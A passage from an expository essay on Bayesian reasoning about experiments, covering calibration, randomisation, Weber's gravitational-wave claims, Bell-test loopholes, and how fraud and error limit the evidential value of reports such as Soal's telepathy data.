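*Calibration* means testing the apparatus on a case where the answer is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its colours. If it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known pattern of lines in the light of hydrogen, physicists have more reason to trust it on a substance nobody has studied.

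Calibration is especially useful to Hana and Ivo, because after their surprising result they know that either the hypothesis is false or the apparatus is faulty. Suppose that a sound apparatus always passes a certain calibration test, and a faulty one passes it one time in twenty. If the apparatus passes, Hana's probability for the hypothesis falls from 78% to about 23%, and Ivo's from 21% to 2%. If it passes a second, independent test, Hana's falls to 1.5%. If it instead fails the first test, Hana returns to 90% and Ivo to 40%, their probabilities before the experiment. So a couple of calibrations would bring them close to agreement if the apparatus is sound, and would show them that they had learned nothing from the experiment if it is faulty. They would do better to calibrate before the experiment, when neither has anything to defend.

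### Why randomise?

When an experiment compares a treated group with an untreated one, the most likely confound is a difference between the people in the two groups. Randomisation lets chance decide who gets the treatment. Any other trait, including one that nobody has thought of, then differs between the groups only by luck, so Kit's bias becomes ordinary noise that shrinks as the groups grow.

Many Bayesians have nevertheless doubted that randomisation is useful. An experimenter who randomises chooses by lottery among possible assignments of patients to groups. By her own estimate, the value of the lottery is the average of the values of those assignments, so at least one assignment is as good as the lottery, and she might as well pick it. This follows from Savage's theory of rational choice, and in 2016 the economist Maximilian Kasy used a similar argument to suggest that randomised trials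 may be worse than the alternatives.

The argument is persuasive for small groups. Suppose there are four patients, two young and two old, and two of the four will be treated. A random draw has a one in three chance of treating both young patients or neither, which would completely confound age with treatment. An experimenter who thinks that age matters should treat one young patient and one old one.

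Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, accept the argument for an experimenter who has only herself to satisfy. But experimenters usually have an audience, such as a drug regulator or the referees of a journal, whose members have different priors. In their model, an experimenter tests a policy on *N* people and then decides whether to apply it to everyone. She chooses the design that maximises

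λ × (expected success by her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected success by the audience's most pessimistic prior)

λ is the weight she gives to her own opinion. If λ is 1, she is an ordinary Bayesian, and some fixed assignment is always at least as good as randomising. If each person in the study also adds something of value, some fixed assignment is nearly always strictly better, and this remains true when λ is slightly below 1.

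For lower values of λ, the answer depends on the size of the study. Whatever fixed assignment the experimenter picks, she never observes some kinds of people with the treatment and never observes others without it. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the audience always includes someone who would expect to lose at least ξ by not knowing the success rates in those missing cases, even if they learned the exact rate in every observed case. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, ξ is one eighth.

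Under any prior, choosing whichever policy did better in a randomised trial gives an expected success rate within √(1/*N*) of what someone who knew the right policy would achieve. For 400 people, that is 5 percentage points. The loss from a fixed assignment is always greater than (1 − λ)ξ, however many people take part. An experimenter who gives equal weight to herself and her audience (λ = ½), with ξ at one eighth, should therefore randomise once she has more than 256 people. Banerjee and colleagues describe randomisation as a way for people with divergent priors to agree on a design, because it assures each of them that the final decision will probably be close to the best one by their own standards.

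The guarantee depends on the audience's priors being fixed before the random draw. Kasy assumes instead that the worst prior is chosen after the draw, as if a critic could see who ended up in which group and then pick an objection to suit. Randomising doesn't help against such a critic. Ann and Bo therefore have good reason to state their objections before the draw and to agree not to add others because of how the groups turned out.

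Experimenters often redraw a lopsided assignment until the groups look balanced. Banerjee and colleagues show that this does little harm. If the experimenter draws *K* assignments and keeps the most balanced, the loss is at most 2√(ln *K*/*N*), which grows very slowly with *K*. But if she insists on near-perfect balance, very few assignments qualify, so the assignment is effectively fixed and the guarantee no longer holds. Assigning people by alphabetical order or time of day has the same defect, because a sceptic can think of a reason why the order or time matters.

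Randomisation deals only with differences between the groups before treatment. If the treated patients feel better because they know they are being treated, or if the instrument reads high whenever the treatment is on, the trial's result includes that difference as well.

### Weber's gravitational waves

The methods for checking apparatus all need a known case to test against, but the physicist Joseph Weber was looking for something nobody had detected. General relativity implies that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber hung up large aluminium bars, measured their vibrations, and counted a signal when two distant bars jumped at the same moment. In 1969 he announced that he had detected the waves.

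According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, his rate was about a thousand times what calculations from Einstein's theory suggested. Other physicists still took him seriously enough to try the experiment themselves, but six other experiments found nothing.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute as it happened and thought it exposed a circle in the logic of experiment. To know whether a detector is good, you have to know whether it gives the right answer. But to know the right answer, here whether strong gravitational waves were hitting the earth, you need a good detector. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, takes this to be Collins's central claim and disputes it. Collins contrasts the detectors with a kind of laser that other scientists had found difficult to copy. They never doubted whether a copy was working, he wrote, because a working one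 could vaporise concrete (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*).

The regress is a severe form of Duhem's problem, and the arithmetic of Hana and Ivo applies. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that Weber's waves are real and gives each critic's detector a 60% chance of being able to register them. Each failure to find anything then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. If the six detectors' faults are independent, six failures have a combined ratio of 0.4 to the sixth power, about 1/244, and confidence falls to under 4%. But if the same doubt applies to all six detectors, the six failures count as one, and the person's confidence falls only to 78%.

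Weber's defences were mostly of this shared kind. His critics analysed their data with a linear method, which was better at detecting short pulses, while Weber preferred a nonlinear one. He came to think that the real waves arrived as longer pulses than everyone expected, which only his method would catch. He also suggested that a bar might store energy in a metastable state (one that a small disturbance can upset), so that a weak wave could release far more energy than it carried.

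The critics tested both ideas. They ran Weber's preferred method on their own data and still found no signal. For two months, Ronald Drever and his colleagues fed their detector pulses too weak to register, to see whether stored energy would amplify any of them, and none were amplified. They also sent trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first would use up any stored energy and so produce a bigger response than the last, but the responses were the same.

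They also calibrated the detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy. They could detect these pulses with the linear method, but nobody could detect them with Weber's method. Weber's analysis also failed an unplanned test. He reported simultaneous signals in two detectors whose data turned out to have been taken four hours apart, which showed that his method could find coincidences where there were none. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected his claim.

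Franklin regards this as an ordinary, reasonable end to a dispute. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarises his view that calibration lets physicists check how well an apparatus produces results independently of how they interpret them. Collins replies that calibration need not have ended the argument. In a later summary of Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, he notes that the critics calibrated with electrostatic pulses, and that one can always ask whether an electrical push on a bar resembles a gravitational wave. Weber could have held out longer by denying the resemblance. Collins insists that he is not accusing the critics of irrationality or saying that replication is impossible.

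Collins and Franklin each have a point, and they disagree less than their dispute suggests. Collins is right that Weber could reject the critics' results without contradicting himself, as Duhem would have expected, and that calibration is informative only to the extent that the known signal resembles the unknown one. But each defense Weber adopted had consequences that others could test, and each time the test went against him. Someone who began with moderate trust in the critics' detectors would have needed a very high prior probability for Weber's waves to still believe in them by 1975. Franklin adds that the case is unusual, because in most physics experiments nobody seriously disputes the calibration signal.

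Collins does describe something the arithmetic leaves out. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), he says that the early critics reported ambiguous results, since finding nothing might mean only that they lacked skill. The physicist Richard Garwin was the first to state in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and others followed. Physicists whose private credence was 20% may have waited to hear where their colleagues stood before saying so.

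Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. Critics had accused him of adjusting the threshold for counting a pulse, and in 1976 he published evidence that his signal did not depend on where he set it. According to Nautilus, nobody tried to answer that paper. In 1977 he described his precautions against bias, including withdrawing from the analysis of the data in 1972.

In 2015 the LIGO observatory detected a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. It was far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered. The LIGO team had combined calibration with blinding. In 2010, for example, a few members secretly moved the detectors' mirrors the way a passing wave would, and the analysts, who knew this might happen but not when, found the signal. The regress had less force by then, partly because of evidence from a pair of stars orbiting each other, one of them a pulsar. Their orbit was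 shrinking at the rate it should if they were losing energy to gravitational waves. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) recounts how this helped settle an earlier dispute among physicists over whether such waves could exist at all.

### Closing the loopholes in Bell tests

Over about fifty years, physicists removed all but one of the auxiliary assumptions from another experiment, one at a time. The question was whether two particles that have interacted and moved apart carry properties that determine the results of measuring them. Quantum mechanics describes no such properties for *entangled* particles. Einstein thought this showed that the theory was incomplete, and for decades it seemed that no experiment could help settle the question.

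The physicist John Bell found one in 1964. A later version is a game in which two players go to separate stations. Each receives a random question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 without knowing what the other was asked. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when their answers must differ. They may agree on any plan beforehand. If both always answer 0, they win in three cases out of four, and no plan does better. To win all four, the first player's answer to question 0 would have to match both of the second player's answers, so those two would be the same. The first player's answer to question 1 would then have to match one of them and differ from the other, which is impossible.

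Particles that carry fixed instructions are like players with a plan, so they can win at most 75% of the time. Quantum mechanics implies that players who measure entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. These figures are far enough apart for an experiment of reasonable size to decide between them, provided that both sides accept the 75% limit.

The limit depends on auxiliary assumptions. When an experiment fails to secure one, physicists call the gap a loophole. One assumption is that neither station can learn the other's question in time to use it. The detection loophole arises because detectors miss many particles. If the experimenters discard every round in which a station gives no answer, the players can win every remaining round. For each of the four pairs of questions, there is a plan that loses only on that pair. The players pick one of these plans at random before each round,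 and the first player stays silent if asked the question that belongs to the losing pair. The first player is then silent half the time, whichever question comes up. A 100% score would therefore not rule out such plans if the detectors at one station missed half of the particles.

For years physicists could close one loophole only by leaving the other open. In 1998 a group in Innsbruck put its stations 400 metres apart and chose the questions so quickly that not even a signal at the speed of light could have passed between the stations in time, but it detected only about 5% of the photon pairs. In 2001 a group in Boulder, Colorado, measured pairs of trapped ions and missed almost none, but the ions were a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, close enough for a signal to pass between them in time. A defender of fixed instructions could still accept both results, though only by supposing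 that a different loophole explained each one.

Three groups closed both loopholes together in 2015. Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. A third station signalled when the electrons had become entangled, and they counted every round it signalled. They won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. This is modest evidence on its own, since the result is only about 5.6 times as probable at a winning rate of 80% as at 75%. The other two groups, in Vienna and Boulder, used photons with very efficient detectors and ran far more rounds. In the Vienna experiment, the chance that particles with fixed instructions would do so well was less than one in 10³⁰.

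A further assumption is that the questions are independent of whatever the particles carry. If something in the past determined both, the particles could carry the right answers in advance and win as often as you like without any signal. This view is called *superdeterminism*. Physicists have made it look more strained by choosing the questions using sources ever more remote from the particles. One test, published in 2018, used the colour of light that had left two quasars about 8 and 12 billion years ago. In another, published the same year, about 100,000 volunteers made the choices by typing 0s and 1s. But a superdeterminist can say that the past also determined the quasars' light and the volunteers' typing.

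No Bell test can rule out a superdeterminism that imitates quantum mechanics, because it gives every result the same probability as quantum mechanics does. Suppose someone starts with 50% on quantum mechanics, 49% on ordinary fixed instructions and 1% on superdeterminism. The tests eliminate the fixed instructions and leave that person with 98% on quantum mechanics and 2% on superdeterminism. Someone who started with 45%, 45% and 10% ends at about 82% and 18%, and further rounds will not bring the two people any closer.

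Most physicists dismiss superdeterminism because the same doubt would undermine every randomised experiment. If a hidden cause could correlate the choice of measurement with the particles' properties, it could also correlate a coin toss with which patients were going to recover anyway. Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer answered in 2020 that the correlation might matter only for quantum measurements and not affect medical trials. They also proposed a different kind of test, which would discriminate between superdeterminism and quantum mechanics. If hidden properties determine the results, repeated measurements on a small, very cold system should be less random than quantum mechanics predicts, provided they are made quickly enough that those properties have little time to change.

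## Fraud and error in the report

The fifth premise is that both sides trust the report of what happened. Ann and Bo have argued about whether the counter works, but they have always agreed about what it read. Most people who hear of an experiment did not see it and know only that somebody has reported a result. That person may have misread the figures, left out the bad days or made up the result.

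### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

In the 1940s the London mathematician Samuel Soal ran thousands of telepathy trials with Gloria Stewart. An assistant concentrated on one of five picture cards, and Mrs Stewart tried to guess which it was without seeing it. Soal and his colleague Frederick Bateman reported 9,410 hits in 37,100 trials. Random guessing succeeds one time in five, so it would give about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77.

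The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed this report in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). He compared pure chance with the hypothesis that telepathy raised her success rate to 25.36%, the rate in the report. Each guess is then worth an average of only 0.0122 bits, but 37,100 of them come to about 453 bits, where Ann and Bo needed 10.9. The likelihood ratio is about 10¹³⁶. (He chose the rate to fit the data. Someone who spread the telepathy hypothesis evenly over every rate from 20% to 100% would get a ratio about 140 times smaller, which hardly matters here.)

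Jaynes did not believe in Mrs Stewart's telepathy before or after he saw these figures. He estimated that if chance and extrasensory perception (ESP) were the only possibilities, he would give ESP odds of about one to ten billion, which a ratio of 10¹³⁶ ought to overwhelm easily. But the report could also have come from careless record-keeping, a little mirror that nobody noticed, researchers who dropped her bad days, or deliberate fabrication. Jaynes calls all of these *deception hypotheses*, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and he thought perhaps a hundred of them were not too far-fetched to consider.

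Many of them would produce 9,410 hits about as easily as telepathy would. When that is so, and the data have eliminated chance, Bayes's rule leaves

P(telepathy | report) ≈ P(telepathy) / [P(telepathy) + P(deception)]

Suppose that Jaynes had given all forms of deception together a probability of 1%.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, honestly reported | 99% | effectively 0 |
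| Deception of some kind | 1% | 99.999999% |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

More hits would not have helped, because the less probable the report is under chance, the more it supports both deception and telepathy, in the same proportion. Jaynes credits Pierre-Simon Laplace with noticing this two centuries earlier, when he wrote that people who tell of miracles weaken the belief they hope to inspire, because their stories make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying.

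### The ceiling on a report

The same reasoning limits what any report can do for Ann and Bo. Suppose Bo thinks that, if H0 is true, there is a probability φ that faked or faulty data would look exactly like data from a device that works. Let L₁ be the likelihood of the reported results under H1, and L₀ their likelihood under H0 if nothing has gone wrong. For Bo, the likelihood ratio of the report is

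L₁ / [(1 − φ)L₀ + φL₁]

As successes accumulate, L₀ becomes negligible beside L₁, and the ratio approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. If φ is 1%, the ratio stays below 100 however many trials are run, so Bo's odds can't rise from 1:100 to better than even. The table assumes that exactly 60% of the reported trials succeeded.

| Trials reported | Ratio if Bo trusts the report | Bo's probability for H1 | Ratio if φ is 1% | Bo's probability for H1 |
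|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.0% | 7.0 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 56 | 36% | 36 | 27% |
| 375 | 1,900 | 95% | 95 | 49% |
| 850 | 27 million | 99.9996% | 100 | 50% |
| No limit | no limit | approaches 100% | 100 | 50% |

Bo can reach 95% only if φ is below 1 in 1,900, or about 0.05%. Otherwise he never gets there, and a larger experiment mainly makes him more suspicious of the data. After 850 trials, his probability that the data are bad has risen from 1% to just over 50%. Ann faces the same limit if H0 is true and she suspects that the people reporting so many failures stand to gain from them.

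Doubt about fraud or error in the report matters early, once the likelihood ratio nears 100, which takes about 230 trials. The small doubts in the theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues don't matter that early.

The ceiling is this low only if the bad data would match H1's prediction. A forger who knows that Ann expects 60% can ensure that, but a broken counter would match it only by chance. If a fault could have produced any count from 425 to 850 successes with equal probability, it had about one chance in 426 of producing exactly 510, whereas a device that works 60% of the time had about one chance in 36. A 1% risk of such a fault limits the ratio to about 1,200, and Bo reaches 92%. The ceiling also rises as the sample grows, because H1's prediction becomes more precise and a fault is less likely to match it. A precise prediction made in advance therefore protects well against accidents but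 not against fraud.

### Matching DNA

The same limit applies to DNA evidence in court. When a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, an expert may tell the jury that only one person in a billion would match by coincidence. But the laboratory could also have swapped two tubes or contaminated one sample with the other. According to *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003), some experts testified in the early days of DNA evidence that false positives were impossible.

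If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the sample came from the suspect is

1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

The random match probability (RMP) is the chance that an unrelated person would match, and the false positive probability (FPP) is the chance that the laboratory would report a match where there is none. With an RMP of one in a billion and no errors, the likelihood ratio is a billion. With the same RMP and an FPP of one in a thousand, it is about 1,000. At that FPP, a less discriminating test with an RMP of one in a million would give a ratio of 999, so the more discriminating test adds almost no evidence.

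Suppose the police have no other evidence, and the suspect is one of 10,000 people who are equally likely to have left the sample. A match from an infallible laboratory makes it 99.999% probable that the suspect left it. A match from a laboratory that errs once in a thousand times makes it about 9% probable. If other evidence had already brought the probability to 50%, a match from the fallible laboratory would raise it to 99.9%. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a court may need an accurate estimate of the error rate to judge how strong the evidence from a match is.

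### How much doubt is reasonable

Bo's 1% was an assumption, but how often data are bad is a factual question. Jaynes thought that scientists agree quickly because they rightly trust each other. He reckoned that they report hundreds of new experiments every month, and that one turns out to have been wrong only about once in a decade. Surveys of scientists are much less reassuring. Daniele Fanelli pooled such surveys in 2009 and found that about 2% of researchers admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, while about 14% said that a colleague had falsified data. In a Dutch survey published in 2022, about 4% of nearly 7,000 researchers admitted to fabrication in the previous three years. The survey used a technique that hides each person's answer, which may explain the higher rate.

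These are rates per researcher, and most researchers who have cheated once have presumably also published honest papers, so the rate per paper should be lower. Direct inspection of data, however, suggests a higher rate. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020 and judged that 14% contained false data. Among the 153 for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, he found false data in 44%. The journal did not request spreadsheets at random, so the 44% can't be generalised to all trials. But he found false data in only 2% of the trials where he saw no spreadsheet, which suggests that readers of a published summary miss most false data.

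Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues reported in 2025 that the output of suspected paper mills, businesses that sell made-up papers to researchers, was doubling about every year and a half. The scientific literature as a whole doubles about every fifteen years.

So 1% is not an overly suspicious figure for a stranger's unaudited report. Even a rate that low matters, because surprising hypotheses are rarely true. Suppose that researchers test 10,000 hypotheses, each with Bo's prior of about 1%. About 100 are true. If 1% of the studies of false hypotheses contain data bad enough to look like a success, they add about 100 false reports. About half of the apparent successes are then wrong, however large the studies were, which matches Bo's 50%. The figure for any particular report should also depend on what the researchers stood to gain from it and on who could have checked it.

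### Reports that drive people apart

Since people trust different sources, the same report can affect them very differently. A believer and a doubter who read about Mrs Stewart learn only that somebody claims she made 9,410 hits under proper precautions, so the report need not bring them closer together. Later in his chapter, Jaynes uses this to explain why public argument so often leaves a country in two hostile camps, as the Dreyfus affair did in France for twenty years. He thought the difference between learning a fact and learning that somebody claims it seldom matters among scientists, because they expect honesty, but that in politics almost everyone suspects that news has been selected to persuade them.

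Jaynes adds that a claim will have the opposite of its intended effect if we already thought deception more probable than the claim. His formula does not quite support this. In the calculation above, the report raised the probability of telepathy a hundredfold, though it remained tiny. Distrust alone only reduces a report's effect. A report lowers the probability of a claim only if the report is more probable when the claim is false than when it is true.

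The same report can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose Lena and Max each give a new device an even chance of working, and then its maker publishes excellent results from his own tests. Lena thinks he would do this 80% of the time if the device worked and 20% if it didn't, so her likelihood ratio is 4 and her probability that it works rises to 80%. Max thinks a maker with a working device would usually send it to an independent laboratory and would publish his own results only 30% of the time, but would publish them 60% of the time if the device were useless. Max's likelihood ratio is 1/2, so his probability falls to 33%. This meets Nielsen and Stewart's condition for polarization. If Max thought the maker was equally likely to publish in either case, he would stay at 50%.

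### Price's challenge

In August 1955 the journal *Science* published George Price's attack on ESP research. Price, a research associate in medicine at the University of Minnesota, had believed in ESP until he read David Hume's argument that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. He accepted that error and luck could not explain the best experiments, which left fraud as the remaining explanation. He described several ways in which Soal could have cheated, though he had no evidence that Soal had.

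Price then asked for "just one experiment" whose result nobody would have to accept on faith in human honesty, as Time's *Science Challenge to Psi* reported. Machines would choose the targets at random, sealed metal containers would hold them, and a committee of twelve prominent men, most hostile to ESP, would watch. If the experiment succeeded, scientists would find it easier to believe in ESP than to believe that the whole committee was dishonest or deluded. In terms of the ceiling, Price wanted to reduce φ below a sceptic's prior for ESP.

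*Science* printed the replies in January 1956. *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?* (Price, 1956) reports that Soal turned the test down because he thought its results would convince people only temporarily. Soal preferred to find more high-scoring subjects and have more investigators test them. He wrote that one could suspect two or three experimenters of faking, but not scores of them, and that the idea of collusion would become "as extinct as the dodo". Price answered that even temporary conviction would be useful, since it would bring new experimenters into the field who would supply the evidence Soal wanted.

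In *Comments on "Science and the Supernatural"* (1956), Joseph Rhine, who ran the parapsychology laboratory at Duke University, recalls a similar challenge from the 1930s, when seven psychologists set conditions for an ESP experiment. He says his colleagues Pratt and Woodruff met the conditions and got a positive result, which silenced the seven but did not convince them. Price went back to the original conditions. The seven had asked for at least two psychologists of recognised competence to direct the work, with one on duty in every session, and had thought it highly desirable to have three from different universities. According to Price, Pratt and Woodruff had not done this.

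Rhine's more serious objection, in *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis* (Rhine, 1956), was that ESP cannot be produced on demand. A subject might score highly one day and at chance the next, so a failure in front of the committee would prove nothing. If he was right, Price's test was like the signal that appears 20% of the time under H1, which can be decisive only if it appears. Repeating the test solves this. If ESP showed itself in one session out of five, twenty blank sessions in a row would have a likelihood ratio of about 1/87. *Extrasensory Perception* (D.W., 1956), the editorial in the same issue, gave a similar answer, that nobody can summon a rainbow or an earthquake but anyone who waits long enough will see one. Rhine's objection holds only if he declines to say how often ESP should appear, and then no run of failures can count against ESP.

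In *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956), the psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven argue that Price's committee is superfluous, because by his own test we should sooner believe that its members lied than that the experiment succeeded. They also deny both that ESP contradicts modern science and that modern science is complete enough to rule it out, and they call his accusations of fraud irresponsible because he had not tried to verify them. Price replied that he could not follow the point about the committee, and that if twelve members were too few, the logical answer was a larger committee.

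Who is right depends on Price's prior. If he gave ESP a probability of exactly zero, Meehl and Scriven are right, because no committee could be large enough. The psychologist Thouless made the same complaint in *The Critics of ESP*, that someone who calls ESP impossible must prefer any explanation that is merely improbable. Suppose instead that Price's prior was Jaynes's one in ten billion. If each of twelve members had an independent 1% chance of being willing to lie, the chance that all twelve were is 1 in 10²⁴, and their testimony would be strong enough to overcome that prior. But adding members does not protect against something that misleads all of them at once. If there were a one in a million chance that a conjuror had fooled the whole committee, their report could raise the probability of ESP only to about one in 10,000. Price's machines were therefore more important to his plan than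 the number of witnesses.

Rhine, Soal, and Meehl and Scriven all objected to any discussion of fraud without evidence. Price replied that it would be hard to prove in 1955 that one person had whispered something to another in 1945. He also quoted Soal, who had written in 1947 that American researchers proclaimed as genuine the sort of marvel that people in England would quickly expose as fraud. He pointed out that the psychologist B. F. Skinner had suggested simple recording devices to Soal in 1948, while the work with Mrs Stewart was still going on, and that Soal had replied dismissively.

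### How Soal's results collapsed

Sixteen years later Price withdrew his accusations in a short letter, *Apology to Rhine and Soal* (Price, 1972). He wrote that he had been highly unfair to Rhine and suspected that he had been similarly unfair to Soal. By then a case was building against Soal over his experiments of 1941–43 with another subject, Basil Shackleton, which followed much the same procedure as those with Mrs Stewart.

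The statistician Chris Scott, who took part in the investigation, describes the case in Scott (1988), *S.G. Soal*. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, Soal admitted in 1956 that he no longer had the original records, which he said he had lost on a train. Handwritten duplicates survived because he had posted them to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad after each session. In 1960 it emerged that one of the agents, Gretl Albert, had reported at the time seeing Soal change 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. Soal had held back publication by threatening to sue for libel. In the 1970s Scott and a colleague looked for traces of such changes and found them in three of the forty sittings, including the one Albert had described. The changes could account for all the apparent telepathy in those three. Most parapsychologists who commented still defended Soal.

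In 1978 Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, published the finding that changed their minds. Soal had supposedly taken his targets from tables of random numbers, but Markwick found runs of up to 25 digits that repeated runs from earlier sessions. Reusing a list could explain the repetition alone, but some of the repeated runs contained extra digits, and nearly all of these matched Shackleton's guesses. When she removed them, the scores fell to chance, as *The ESP Experiments of Soal* reports. Soal had probably left gaps or easily altered digits in his target lists, then filled in or changed them once he knew the guesses. Markwick concluded that all his card-guessing work "must, as the evidence stands, be discredited".

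Her evidence got past the ceiling because it concerned the inserted digits, about which telepathy and fraud make very different predictions. The two hypotheses predict about the same number of hits overall, so no total could separate them. The probability that ten inserted digits would all be hits is about one in ten million by luck, one in a million for a telepath with a 25% success rate, and close to 100% under fraud.

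Markwick's 1978 paper did not cover the data Jaynes used. In 2000 Donald West, also of the Society, asked her to examine Mrs Stewart's records, and they published their results in 2018. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, most of the score sheets were copies Soal had made years later, with crude imitations of witnesses' signatures. Bateman said his signature on one was a forgery. On the few originals, some digits that scored hits differed from the rest in ink or alignment. The sheets from four sessions in which Mrs Stewart guessed from Antwerp, while the agents were in London, look genuine. But she posted her guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open before he passed them to Bateman.

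Sceptics and psychical researchers now agree that Soal committed fraud, but they still disagree about ESP. The Society, which had published some of his defenders, now runs the encyclopedia that calls his fraud the most serious in the field. Scott complains that believers simply cite different experiments now. They had some justification, since Rhine had already written in 1956 that one could set aside all of Soal's work, and Rhine's own, without seriously weakening the case for ESP. But the exposure of Soal's fraud should also have raised everyone's estimate of φ for the remaining experiments, because those who knew his work had thought it unusually secure.

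Markwick found a method of fraud that no critic had suggested beforehand. Price had suggested methods that needed collaborators, and the psychologist C. E. M. Hansel thought that the agents had switched cards. Soal could show that Hansel's theory did not explain all the data, but he could not refute the general suspicion of fraud, which did not depend on anyone guessing the method.

### More laboratories

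Rhine and Soal both thought that independent confirmation was the real protection against fraud, and the arithmetic supports them if the confirmation really is independent. If two laboratories each have a 1% risk of producing bad data that would imitate H1, and the risks are independent, the chance that both have gone wrong is 1 in 10,000. Bo's ceiling then rises to 10,000, and he can reach 99%. The gain depends heavily on how much the laboratories share.

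| Laboratories that all report H1 | Risks fully independent | A tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 91% | 50% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | 91% | 50% |

The figures are the highest probabilities for H1 that Bo can reach. In the middle column, there is one chance in a thousand that something has corrupted every laboratory's data at once, such as a bug in software they all use or a technician who trained all their staff. Bo would then stay below 95% even with two hundred laboratories. So a second laboratory should differ from the first in staff, equipment and code, and preferably in what its staff hope to find. Similarly, a second DNA test at another laboratory guards against a contaminated tube only if the sample was divided before the contamination.

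Laboratories can also collectively mislead readers without sharing anything or lying. If 400 of them test a useless device, about 20 will get a result that is significant at the 5% level. If only those 20 publish, a reader sees 20 independent confirmations. Selective publication needs no conspiracy, so it avoids Rhine's objection that only an extremely biased person could explain decades of positive ESP reports by wholesale deception. Jaynes's list of deception hypotheses also includes selective reporting. Soal tested 160 people, who made 128,350 guesses, and found nothing until he scored each guess against the cards before and after its target. Two people, Shackleton and Mrs Stewart, then stood out.

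When other researchers tested Shackleton and Mrs Stewart, most of the results were at chance. Rhine's colleague Pratt tested Mrs Stewart in the United States and found no effect, though this was long after she had supposedly lost her powers. The most important replication would have been a test by an outsider while the scores were high, but Soal generally refused to allow such tests of Shackleton.

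### Doubters who run the test themselves

People who doubt an experimenter's honesty can run the experiment themselves. Thouless thought this was a better way to convince them than ever more elaborate precautions, because only the experimenter knows for certain whether the experimenter has cheated. He called it the "Warner way", after Lucien Warner, a professor who convinced himself in 1937 by testing a promising subject with a simple design. Thouless suggested that laboratories lend their best subjects to sceptics for short series of trials.

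Running the experiment oneself removes one deception hypothesis for one person. Warner knew that he had not faked his data, but he could still have missed a trick by his subject, and nobody else had more reason to trust him than before. Luck is a problem too. If a hundred sceptics each run one trial series on a useless subject, about five will get a result significant at the 5% level by chance, and some of those may become sincere converts. Others tend to treat a convert's word as especially good evidence. Rhine wrote that the conversion of Soal, a leading critic of the Duke experiments, had stopped a lot of the criticism in the 1940s.

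The approach works far better when the effect appears every time. Jaynes and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for finding the frequencies in a fading signal, such as those chemists measure in nuclear magnetic resonance. It improved on the usual method by orders of magnitude, and at first nobody believed them. Jaynes thought that other scientists would have accepted a claimed improvement of 50% at once, but found it more probable that he and Bretthorst were charlatans than that any method could be so good. So the two gave away their computer programs, and doubters tried the method on data they chose themselves. Doubters no longer had to trust them, because anyone could easily repeat the test and it did not depend on the mood of a gifted subject.

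When Laplace was young, educated people also dismissed reports of meteorites as folklore. After a fall at L'Aigle in 1803, French scientists could examine the fragments, and Laplace changed his mind. ESP researchers had no comparable physical evidence to share. Decades later, in the Transparent Psi Project, believers and sceptics jointly planned an experiment that let outsiders check the data as they came in.

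### When everyone agrees

More confirmations can even reduce confidence, as Lachlan Gunn and colleagues showed in their 2016 paper *Too Good to Be True*. They mention an ancient Jewish rule that judges could not convict a defendant of a capital crime unanimously, because the absence of dissent suggested that something had gone wrong. They apply the idea to police line-ups and to the tests computers use to find prime numbers for cryptography.

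Suppose witnesses look at a line-up one at a time. Each picks out the suspect 50% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 10% of the time if not. There is also a 1% chance that the police have arranged the line-up so badly that everyone picks the suspect, guilty or not. Before any witness looks, the probability of guilt is 50%.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
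| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 52% |

Honest witnesses pick a guilty suspect only half the time, so all ten should do so only about once in a thousand line-ups. A line-up rigged so that every witness picks the suspect is ten times as probable as that, and its result is no evidence of guilt. If nine of the ten had picked the suspect and one had not, the line-up could not have been rigged in this way, and the suspect would almost certainly be guilty.

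The same test applies to a series of experiments. If an effect is real and twenty small studies each have a 50% chance of detecting it, about ten should succeed. The chance that all twenty succeed is about one in a million.

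## Experiments designed jointly by opponents

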